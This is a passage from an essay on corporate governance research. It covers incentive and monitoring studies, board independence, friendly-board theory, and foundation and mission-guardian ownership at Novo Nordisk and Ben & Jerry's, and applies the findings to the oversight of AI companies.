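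The study also measured things that are easy to measure. The airline reported no fuel-related safety incidents, but Gosnell and colleagues had no detailed safety data, so they could not test whether captains took subtler risks to save fuel. If an AI company counted how many tests each team ran before a launch, teams would probably run more, but it is unclear whether a researcher would still raise a vague worry that no metric covers.

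### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. Whenever parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. They abolished it at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four never had a fine.

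| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Average lateness appears to rise after the fine's removal mostly because the average for the fine period includes the first few weeks, when parents were still adjusting. By the last eight weeks of the fine, they were already late about 18 times a week.

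Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for this result. One is that fines crowd out good motives, and people often cite the study as proof of that. The other assumes that parents had no good motives to lose. The contract gave a closing time but didn't specify what would happen to parents who missed it. A selfish parent might have avoided being late too often for fear that the owner would eventually expel the child. When the owner announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents inferred that she was probably mild and would do nothing worse, and being late was worth more than 10 shekels to them. They still believed she was mild after the fine was removed, so they had no reason to change back.

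The social-norms explanation is that parents at first saw the teacher as doing them a favour, and people accept favours with restraint. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people buy as much of a service as suits them. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market rate. This explanation has more difficulty accounting for why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, since one might expect the teacher's patience to become a favour again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that once people have bought something, it remains a commodity. They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

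Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In their initial results, a fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the norm explanation requires. This gives some reason to doubt the original finding, but survey respondents may not know what they would do when a meeting runs over. The original study also had a small sample of ten centres in one city. Its finding deserves some weight, but much less than its fame suggests.

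The choice of explanation affects how a regulator should design penalties. Suppose an AI company must report serious incidents within a few days and faces only a small fixed fine for delay. If the company behaves like the selfish parents, it will infer from the fine that nothing worse will happen, and the regulator could respond by threatening a harsher penalty for repeated delay. If the company had been reporting promptly out of a sense of duty, a larger fine might still work, but the company would then weigh the fine against the benefit of delay instead of acting out of duty, and the regulator would have to detect the delays. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have brought the parents back on time.

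### Paying people for work they already value

Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an experiment in which they paid participants a flat fee to attempt 50 questions from an intelligence test and promised some of them an extra sum for each correct answer. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those promised 1 or 3 shekels, and also worse than those promised nothing extra. The weak minimum in the Zurich experiment likewise produced worse results than no minimum.

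Psychologists have studied payment far more than fines. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments, most of which gave people an interesting task and then observed whether they carried on with it in their free time. Paying people for doing or finishing the task made them carry on less, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Paying them for doing it well also made them carry on less, by about 0.3, while praise made them carry on more. The experiments were mostly short and involved students and children, and an employer cares more about how people work while they are still being paid.

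In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people received incentives, but less strongly when the incentive depended directly on performance. It predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. This is a reason for an AI company to be careful about paying researchers for each flaw they find in a model, since it might get a longer list of flaws with less thought given to each. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, a newer meta-analysis, covers 192 articles and 93,552 workers. It relates their motivation to outcomes such as burnout and engagement, but does not test what happens when an employer introduces a reward.

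### Electronic monitoring across many workplaces

The captains' experience looks unusually good compared with the general record of electronic monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of people whom employers or experimenters had monitored electronically.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
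| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Misconduct at work | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small, and monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The figure for performance is an average over workplaces that differ a good deal. Given the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.2 in one workplace to 0.2 in another. An employer therefore can't assume that monitoring will leave performance unchanged, even though it has no reliable effect across workplaces.

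The link with misconduct would worry agency theorists most, since monitoring is supposed to prevent misconduct. But the evidence for this link comes from reports by employees and their co-workers, and only one of the studies took place in a laboratory. Monitoring may provoke people into misbehaving, or managers may introduce it where people already misbehave.

Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. A few minutes of monitoring in an experiment evidently doesn't reproduce the experience of being monitored at work for years. However, many of the workplace studies come from call centres, where the work is highly standardised and managers may combine monitoring with other pressures.

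In these studies, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave people feedback on their work and roughly zero when it didn't. The drop in job satisfaction was also larger with feedback. Virgin Atlantic's captains received feedback too but showed no such harm. Theirs came in a private monthly letter, which is much gentler than a running score, and they could decide for themselves what to do about it.

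Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. These findings fit the case of the captains, whom the airline had told what it was measuring and why. Siegel and colleagues also tried to compare purposes, but had too few studies to reach a firm conclusion. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China and found better performance under monitoring, whether its aim was to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. One survey does not outweigh 32 samples, but it is another sign that the effect of monitoring varies from place to place.

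### What people do when nobody is measuring

The best evidence that observation can crowd out effort comes from *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, an experiment in which economists hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work, not their punctuality. Monitoring improved quality only when mistakes carried a harsh penalty. But monitored students were substantially less punctual regardless of the penalty. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring made no difference to that.

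Observation alone has not been shown to make people worse at the tasks observed, and both the captains and the call-centre employees improved at them. The danger is that unobserved work suffers. Laboratory evidence that payment crowds out motivation is strong, but workplace evidence is weaker, and incentives at work often increase output. The well-known day-care fine applied to customers rather than employees, and its effect may not have been crowding out at all.

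This leaves a large gap for anyone designing oversight of an AI company, because much of the valuable effort there is hard to observe. For example, a safety researcher may decide to spend another week on an odd result, or an executive may decide to tell the board about a problem before anyone asks. None of these field experiments covered senior executives or safety researchers. The Costa Rican chief executives played a short game with strangers, and the captains' study did not measure candour.

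An AI company could fill part of this gap itself by introducing a new form of monitoring in some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, and comparing how many concerns each team raises. Fewer concerns might mean that there were fewer problems or that people were keeping quiet about them. The call centre avoided this ambiguity by checking more pledges than it admitted to. An AI company could plant a few harmless faults in its test results and see whether monitored teams still report the ones that nobody asked them to look for.

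## Independent boards and the combined chair and chief executive

Shareholders in a large company can't watch the chief executive themselves, so they elect a board of directors to do it. At many American companies the chief executive also chairs the board. The debate between agency and stewardship theorists began over whether one person should hold both jobs. Agency theorists object that the chair sets the agenda and leads the discussion, so a chief executive who is also chair has considerable influence over their own supervisors. Stewardship theorists favour combining the jobs because it makes authority clear.

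*Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (Donaldson and Davis, 1991) compared shareholders' returns at American corporations with and without a separate chair. Corporations that combined the jobs had a higher return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital. Donaldson and Davis concluded that the results contradicted agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory. But a board may reward a chief executive for good results by adding the job of chair, in which case the profits came first. High profits are also weak evidence of motive, since a selfish chief executive who owned many shares would want them too.

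Later researchers mostly found no effect in either direction. In 1998 Dan Dalton and colleagues pooled 31 studies of whether the chief executive also chairs the board and 54 studies of how many directors are independent, meaning that they neither work for the company nor have significant business ties to it. Neither had much systematic relation to financial performance. Dalton and Dalton returned to both questions in *Integration of Micro and Macro Studies in Governance Research* (2010) and reported "virtually no evidence" of a link. Yu, in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, reviewed 314 studies and traced their conflicting results to differences in samples, research designs and measures of performance. At the end of 2025, 46% of S&P firms still had a combined chair and chief executive, according to FCLTGlobal's *CEO tenure is more important than the CEO chair debate* (2026).

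Some narrower results do favour one side. *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance* (Wang, 2022) combines 85 studies and finds that companies with combined roles made worse acquisitions. Agency theorists would most expect problems in acquisitions, because running a bigger company brings a chief executive more pay and prestige even if shareholders lose money on the purchase. *Are Chinese CEOs Stewards or Agents?* (2014), which covers 1,036 listed Chinese companies, reports that the effects of combining the roles and of keeping chief executives in office longer support stewardship theory.

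The choice can matter even if its average effect is zero. Suppose half of all companies do best when the chief executive also chairs the board, the other half do best with a separate chair, and every board chooses correctly. The two groups could then perform equally well, and a researcher comparing them would find no effect, although a law imposing either arrangement on every company would harm half of them. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach note in their survey of research on boards that many studies measure the combined effect of how companies choose directors and what those directors then do. In 2013, Ryan Krause and Matthew Semadeni found some evidence that the best arrangement varies between companies. Separating the roles tended to help companies that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well.

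### Rules that forced companies to add outsiders

To avoid this problem, researchers needed companies that had to change their boards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required a listed company's audit committee, the directors responsible for its accounts, to be entirely independent. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most listed companies to have an independent majority on the whole board. Wintoki (2019) points out that little systematic evidence supported these rules when they were adopted, since large studies of the preceding decades had generally found no link between independence and performance.

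*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used the rules as a natural experiment. In a 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues, 36% of the companies did not meet the audit-committee rule in 2000. Over the next five years, those companies raised their share of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than the other companies did, or roughly one seat on a board of ten.

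The researchers also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company, using the number of stock analysts who followed it, how much their profit forecasts differed and how wrong those forecasts were. On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference to performance, but it helped at companies that were easy to learn about and hurt at those that were hard to learn about. In the draft, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors raised the annual return on assets by 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to understand and lowered it by 3.9 points at the hardest. Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, rose by 19% in the first group and fell by 31% in the second.

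These effects are too large to take literally. One new director in ten is unlikely to destroy almost a third of a company's value, and the published figures may differ from those in the draft. Technology shares also collapsed during the period, which may have hurt some of the harder-to-understand companies for reasons unrelated to their boards. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it was the same for all three analyst measures and for profits, market value and stock returns.

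It also makes sense in theory. An independent director is less likely than an insider to indulge the chief executive, but knows less about the business. Replacing the insider helps the company if the self-serving decisions that the newcomer prevents would have done more harm than the mistakes the newcomer makes through ignorance. Those mistakes become more common as information becomes harder to obtain, and beyond some point the company is better off with the insider. Companies seem to have acted on this to a small extent before the rules. In 1996 the easiest companies to understand had 6.9 percentage points more independent directors than the hardest. By 2005 the difference was 2 points.

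A frontier AI company is probably hard for an outsider to understand. A new director would have to learn what the latest model can do, how far to trust the tests of it, and which of several disagreeing research teams is right. Analysts' forecasts are a poor guide to this difficulty, because a company could have very predictable sales and a model whose dangers hardly anyone outside its laboratories understands.

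Requiring a company to appoint independent directors can also make it easier for outsiders to understand. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) studied 1,849 companies around the same reforms. It measured unequal information by the part of the gap between a share's buying and selling prices that reflects some traders knowing more than others. The typical increase in the proportion of independent directors, 18 percentage points, reduced this measure by about 6%. Managers also issued forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The study measured what the public could learn, not what directors heard in private.

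They found one exception, among managers who were probably entrenched because they owned many shares or had been in charge when most of the independent directors arrived. These managers' forecasts became less precise after the reform. They may have responded to tougher oversight by disclosing less.

### Why a selfish chief executive may confide in a friendly board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira had already modelled this response in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, the board monitors the chief executive and may take over a decision. It also gives advice, which is better if the board knows more about the company. The chief executive values good advice but prefers somewhat different projects than the shareholders do and dislikes losing control.

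Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something the directors don't know and decides whether to tell them. Next, the board decides how hard to monitor. An informed board monitors harder, because it has more to gain from taking over a decision it understands. If the chief executive keeps control, the board gives advice, and the company goes ahead with a project.

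The chief executive can predict all this before deciding whether to speak. In a simplified version, let v be the value of better advice to the chief executive and k the cost to them of being overruled. Let r₁ be the chance that an informed board overrules them and r₀ the chance that an uninformed one does. The chief executive will tell the board only if

v > k × (r₁ − r₀)

A more independent board disagrees with the chief executive more often, so it has more use for what it learns, and the right-hand side is larger. In an invented example, v is 3, k is 10, and shareholders gain 20 whenever the board overrules a bad project and 10 when it gives informed advice.

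| | Tough board | Friendly board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of overruling if informed | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of overruling if uninformed | 20% | 10% |
| Expected cost of candour to the chief executive | 4 | 2 |
| Does the chief executive tell the board? | No | Yes |
| Shareholders' expected gain | 4 | 16 |

The friendly board gives better advice. It also overrules the chief executive more often, 30% of the time compared with 20%, because it knows more. Shareholders would gain 22 from a tough board that knew everything, but the chief executive controls the information and won't give it to such a board.

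Nobody in Adams and Ferreira's model is a steward. The chief executive isn't offended by distrust and has no goodwill to withdraw, but candour is riskier when the listener is more likely to act against the speaker. The break-even rule for control included a hidden loss only when the overseer controlled a steward, but the model implies that controlling an agent can have one too. An overseer can therefore have good reason to limit control, even if they assume, as Hume recommended, that everyone in office may be a knave.

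The two reasons for restraint lead to different remedies. A steward who resents a check may accept it if the board explains it well or applies it to everyone. The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model cares only about what the board will do with the information, so a warmer tone would make no difference. But if directors can learn the same facts from staff, auditors or outside testers, withholding them no longer protects the chief executive, and shareholders can have a board that is both tough and informed. Adams and Ferreira also consider having one board advise and another monitor. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers, but only if they don't tell the monitors what they hear, which leaves the monitors as uninformed as before.

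Friendliness works worst for the information that matters most. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has test results that might lead the board to cancel a major launch, and that cancellation would cost them 100 instead of 10. Telling even the friendly board now has an expected cost of 20, far more than the 3 that its advice is worth. The chief executive would speak up only if doing so raised the chance of cancellation by less than 3 percentage points, and a board that unlikely to act hardly needs to know. A friendly board may therefore hear a lot about strategy and very little about a reason to stop. (Lack of candour was also the reason OpenAI's board gave for removing Sam Altman in 2023.)

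### What busy and independent boards did to innovation

If Adams and Ferreira are right, boards that monitor hard should give worse advice. *The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) looked for this in S&P 1500 companies between 1998 and 2006. It defined a board's monitoring as intense if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, pay and nomination committees.

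Such boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, they allowed less excess pay, and their companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. But Faleye and colleagues also report that the same companies made worse acquisitions, invested less in research and obtained lower-quality patents. Their Tobin's q was lower too, so the harm to shareholders seems to have outweighed the benefit. The losses were greater at companies that needed more advice.

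Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who doesn't feel supported will avoid risky projects and stick to routine ones. That fits both a steward who feels distrusted and an agent who fears dismissal. Another possible explanation is that directors on two committees have little time left to think about strategy, in which case the company could solve the problem by appointing more directors. This is plausible because the share of independent directors serving on several committees rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*. Companies also were not randomly assigned to intense monitoring, and some may have chosen it because they were already in trouble.

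*Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) has a better design because it relies on the regulatory changes. Companies that moved to independent boards obtained more patents, and those patents received more citations in total. This is compatible with the finding about intense monitoring, because the extra citations went mainly to incremental patents in the middle of the range, not to breakthroughs, and the companies concentrated on familiar and crowded areas of technology. Managers may have pursued more patents because a board with limited knowledge can count patents more easily than it can judge an unfamiliar idea.

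Some evidence directly supports friendlier boards. *The bright side of co-opted boards* examines directors who joined after the current chief executive took office and may therefore feel some loyalty to that executive. Each additional director of this kind was associated with about 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company. Most of the effect came from formally independent directors, so a director can meet the legal definition of independence and still be on good terms with the chief executive.

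But a board can also be friendly because the chief executive has captured it. In *External Networking*, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors with whom they already had ties. They acknowledge that this could be harmless, since a chief executive may know who would make a good director and may be more open with people they know. But using cases in which directors had died or retired, they found that ties to the chief executive reduced the company's value, especially where it had few other checks on management. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlation with patents, and it suggests that a friendly board is safest where someone else monitors management.

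### Control and collaboration together

Sundaramurthy and Lewis (2003), in *Control and collaboration*, argued that a board needs to be both tough and friendly, and that relying on either approach alone can start a cycle that keeps a company on a failing course.

In both the collaborative and the controlling cycle, the people who know that the plan is failing are the least likely to tell the board. In the collaborative cycle, early success makes directors and executives confident in each other, so directors ask fewer questions. When results get worse, the group blames bad luck and carries on. The controlling cycle begins with suspicion, and executives respond by defending their past decisions and hiding bad news. Directors notice the defensiveness and tighten control, which gives executives more to hide.

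Sundaramurthy and Lewis recommend combining trust in people's abilities with open conflict about decisions. Directors can assume that an executive means well and still expect them to make mistakes, as everyone does. At an AI company, the board might ask a different senior researcher to argue against each major release, regardless of who proposed it. The laboratory experiments offer some support for this approach, because workers objected less to a control that was not aimed at them personally.

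The argument is theoretical, but later research on dealings between companies is consistent with part of it. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) draw on a 2015 meta-analysis by Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau, which found that detailed contracts and trust tended to go together, and that both were associated with better relationships and less opportunism. That weakens the claim that formal control generally drives out trust. But companies negotiate their contracts, whereas a chief executive may have little say in how the board monitors the role.

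Adams and Ferreira's model also shows a weakness in the proposal. When a chief executive confides in the board during a collaborative discussion, the board can use those facts in a controlling one. If a secret is serious enough, a self-interested chief executive won't reveal it in any style of discussion, so the board needs another way to find out.

### Good for shareholders, good for the public

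Nearly all of this research evaluates boards by their effect on profits, share prices or patents, and none of it directly measures harm to the public. If an AI company's board delayed a profitable but dangerous model, the data would show lower returns and less innovation, and a researcher might well conclude that the directors were badly informed.

If intense monitoring makes executives prefer routine projects, shareholders may lose a breakthrough, but the public may also be spared a reckless launch. But executives might become just as cautious about unconventional safety research, which also fails often and takes years to produce results. The patent studies can't distinguish between these outcomes.

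Companies under intense monitoring have better accounts, which come closer to a public benefit because people outside the company rely on them. Gordon (2008) argues that the law can use independent directors to improve disclosure and compliance, which are public goods in that other investors and companies also benefit. Directors overseeing accounts can draw on detailed standards and a large profession of auditors, but the directors of an AI company have much less to rely on when they assess whether a model is safe to release.

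The rules of the early 2000s also defined independence by a director's ties to the company and its managers. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, owning shares, even a large number, does not by itself disqualify a director. A director with a large stake has good reason to stop a chief executive from wasting money, but much less reason to stop a launch that would make shareholders rich and put other people at risk. To protect those people, an AI company would need some directors who are independent of its shareholders as well as its managers.

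## Firms with a mission: Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's

A few companies already have mission guardians. These are people or bodies that are independent of ordinary investors and have legal power to protect a company's purpose, but hold no ordinary ownership stake in it. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, a charitable foundation holds most of the votes and firmly controls the company. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, directors who chose their own successors had the job of protecting the company's social mission from the conglomerate that owned it, but they lost their seats after years of lawsuits.

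### How market pressure wears away a purpose

Founders install guardians because they expect outside investors to weaken the company's purpose. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named this process "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their theory and applies it to AI companies. Under Hart and Zingales's theory, a company can drift even if every shareholder would prefer it to behave well.

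Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. One shareholder would gain $100 by selling but would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution, so they would refuse if their decision settled the matter. In a large company, however, the chance that one small holding decides the outcome may be one in a thousand. Refusing then costs the shareholder $100 for an average benefit they value at $1, so they sell, as does everyone who reasons the same way. Managers who want to keep their jobs can foresee the bid and start polluting before it arrives. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company may drift toward such conduct even without a bidder.

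Becoming a public benefit corporation addresses the directors' belief about their duty, but it does not address the bidder. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Delaware law accepts the directors' balance between profit and purpose if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Directors can therefore protect the public at investors' expense, or do the opposite. People affected by the company cannot sue over the balance, and shareholders normally still elect the board.

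There is little good evidence on how public benefit corporations behave. In 2021, Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the purpose statements of publicly traded ones and found them generally too vague to be a reliable check. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Solomon studied venture funding and found that conventional, profit-seeking funds were willing to invest in these companies. Such funds probably didn't expect directors to sacrifice much profit. Neither study tested whether public benefit corporations treat the public better than similar ordinary companies do, so an overseer can infer very little about an AI company's future conduct from its choice of this legal form.

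Hart and Zingales suggest stronger remedies, including shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Novo Nordisk has shares with unequal votes, and a foundation controls the ones with more votes.

### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that owns a business. Typically an entrepreneur gives it the company's shares permanently. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can demand its dividends or sell it. Its board has to follow the founder's charter, which usually means preserving the company and spending the dividends on a good cause. Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that most of these boards elect their own members. A Danish government agency checks that boards obey the law and their charters. It can replace a board, though it rarely does, and it has no power over business decisions.

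The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it owns more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares, through an investment company, but holds more than 70% of the votes. This is possible because some shares carry more votes than others. For example, if a foundation held 25 shares with ten votes each and the public held 75 shares with one vote each, the foundation would own 25% of the shares but have 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%. The public could still share in the profits, but no bidder could take over the company without the foundation's consent.

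Agency theorists should expect this arrangement to work badly. The foundation's board members do not get richer when profits rise, no hostile bidder can replace lazy managers, and the board answers mainly to itself. Thomsen accepts that in theory this should be "a recipe for disaster". He suggests that it often works because board members identify with the foundation and would rather own a successful business than a failing one, which is close to what stewardship theorists would say. But agency theorists could point out that success also brings the board prestige and more money to give away.

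### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012.

| | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed or absorbed by another company | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets that owners' capital finances | 52% | 42% |
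| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Foundation-owned companies also survived longer, and their largest owner's stake varied less over time. The typical variation was 3.5 percentage points smaller than in other companies, after adjusting for differences such as size. Some of this stability follows almost by definition, since a foundation with a duty to keep its company will seldom sell it. Foundation-owned companies also replaced managers less often, after adjusting for the number of managers. That could reflect patience or weak managers keeping their jobs.

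The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others 38, but the main findings also held among large companies. Compared with family-owned companies, foundation-owned companies had no advantage in closures, but their estimated survival was still longer. Founders are also unlikely to set up a foundation for a business they expect to fail, so some of these companies may have been sturdier from the start. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research.

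The evidence on returns is mixed. Thomsen's review describes a study of large Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 that found no significant difference in profitability. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies found lower average returns and slower sales growth, but the large ones earned more than other large companies and the small ones earned less than other small companies. Another comparison found better results at foundation-owned companies that sold shares to the public and worse results at those that didn't. In earlier work, Thomsen had tested and rejected the explanation that foundations need outside investors to monitor management for them. These studies suggest that a large company can prosper without an owner who personally wants the profits, but it is much less clear whether foundation ownership makes it prosper.

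None of this measures benefits to the public. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* comes a little closer. It describes a study across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings depend heavily on companies' disclosures and policies, so they would be a poor guide to whether a company would hold back a dangerous product.

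Thomsen suggests that foundation ownership may suit research-intensive companies, where outsiders cannot easily judge what they are getting, and this describes frontier AI companies well. But foundations dislike diluting their control, which makes it harder to raise outside money, and frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that the pressure for profit on these companies may come less from shareholders than from employees paid in shares and from the technology companies that supply computing power. Even a foundation that held every vote could not stop the best researchers from leaving.

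### The foundation replaces the board

By 2025 Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar. The board proposed to add a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the two had failed to agree. The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors would leave the twelve-member board. Novo Nordisk reported that Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November. He already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

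The foundation did what agency theorists want a large owner to do. It followed the company's results, lost confidence in the directors and used its votes to replace them. Following the results was monitoring, and replacing the directors was a much stronger form of control. Yet the foundation's own role looks more like stewardship, because its board was managing money that belonged to none of its members, and its stated aim was to help the company grow again. The case therefore combines stewardship and control without contradiction, since people who were arguably stewards themselves used control on others.

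The dispute was about how much the board needed to change, and the foundation did not accuse the directors of selfishness. Sørensen thanked them for governing the company through years of unprecedented growth. An overseer with a majority of the votes can act on a disagreement about judgement without having to prove misconduct. This power is valuable at an AI company, where an executive may be sincerely wrong about a model's dangers.

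But both sides at Novo Nordisk wanted the company to grow, as its other shareholders presumably did, so the episode is no evidence that a foundation would give up large profits to protect the public. The episode also brought the foundation much closer to the people it oversees. Thomsen expects "managerial distance", the degree of separation between a foundation and its company, to help board members identify with the foundation's goals. Sørensen now leads both boards, for a planned two to three years. If his strategy for the company disappoints, the foundation's board will have to judge the work of its own chair.

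### When staff and employer share a mission

Novo Nordisk's foundation and its departing directors at least agreed on the company's purpose. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's 2005 paper, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, concluded that an employer can rely less on strong financial incentives if its workers share its mission.

A simplified version of their model shows why. A worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and this effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth V to the employer, who pays a bonus b for it. A worker who believes in the project also gets satisfaction worth m from its success. The worker will then choose

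e = b + m

The employer expects to earn (b + m)(V − b), which is highest when

b = (V − m)/2

so the worker's effort is (V + m)/2. A stronger belief in the mission reduces the bonus and raises the effort. The table sets V at 1 and compares a worker who does not care about the mission with one for whom m is 0.4. The last row shows what happens if the employer hires the believer, then abandons the mission and leaves the bonus as it was.

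| | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker indifferent to the mission | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Worker shares the mission | 0.3 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Employer abandons the mission | 0.3 | 30% | 0.21 |

The benefit depends entirely on the worker and employer sharing a mission. In this example, an employer that recruits believers and then changes its mission does worse than one that never had believers. An AI company that hires researchers to make AI safe could lose much of their voluntary effort if they decide the company now cares mainly about winning, even if its mission statement stays the same. Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation, since people who joined for the old mission have reason to resist a new one.

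Their result concerns bonuses and is not an argument for dropping checks, since a worker devoted to a mistaken plan will also work harder at it. In this simple version of the model, closer monitoring does not reduce the worker's satisfaction, so the model cannot show whether control discourages stewards.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined ice cream with progressive causes. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business. Fried and Reiter describe in detail the unusual board that Unilever agreed to in order to win the deal. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

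The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed the staff.

| | Novo Nordisk | Ben & Jerry's under Unilever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | A foundation whose board elects its own members | Nine directors who elected their own successors |
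| Guardian's votes as a shareholder | More than 70% | None |
| Who controls the business | A company board on which the foundation's votes decide most seats | A chief executive whom Unilever appointed |
| Guardian's purpose | A stable company, medical research and charity | The social mission and the brand |
| Outside check on the guardian | A public agency that enforces the charter | The courts, if someone sued |

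The design treated Unilever, the owner, as an agent that would sacrifice the mission for profit, and the nine directors as stewards who needed hardly any control. This worked tolerably well for two decades, and they settled their conflicts in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would violate the social mission.

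The arrangement broke down over Israel. The board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories was inconsistent with the company's values, and in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger. At the chief executive's direction, the announcement also said that the brand would stay in Israel on different terms. The board told the press that this did not reflect its position. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names for as long as he liked.

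The board sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. In 2024 it sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking donations and public statements. Unilever denied the claims. An arbitrator had already found that the company acted reasonably in rejecting the first charities that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then limited directors at Ben & Jerry's to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left, though Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose further directors.

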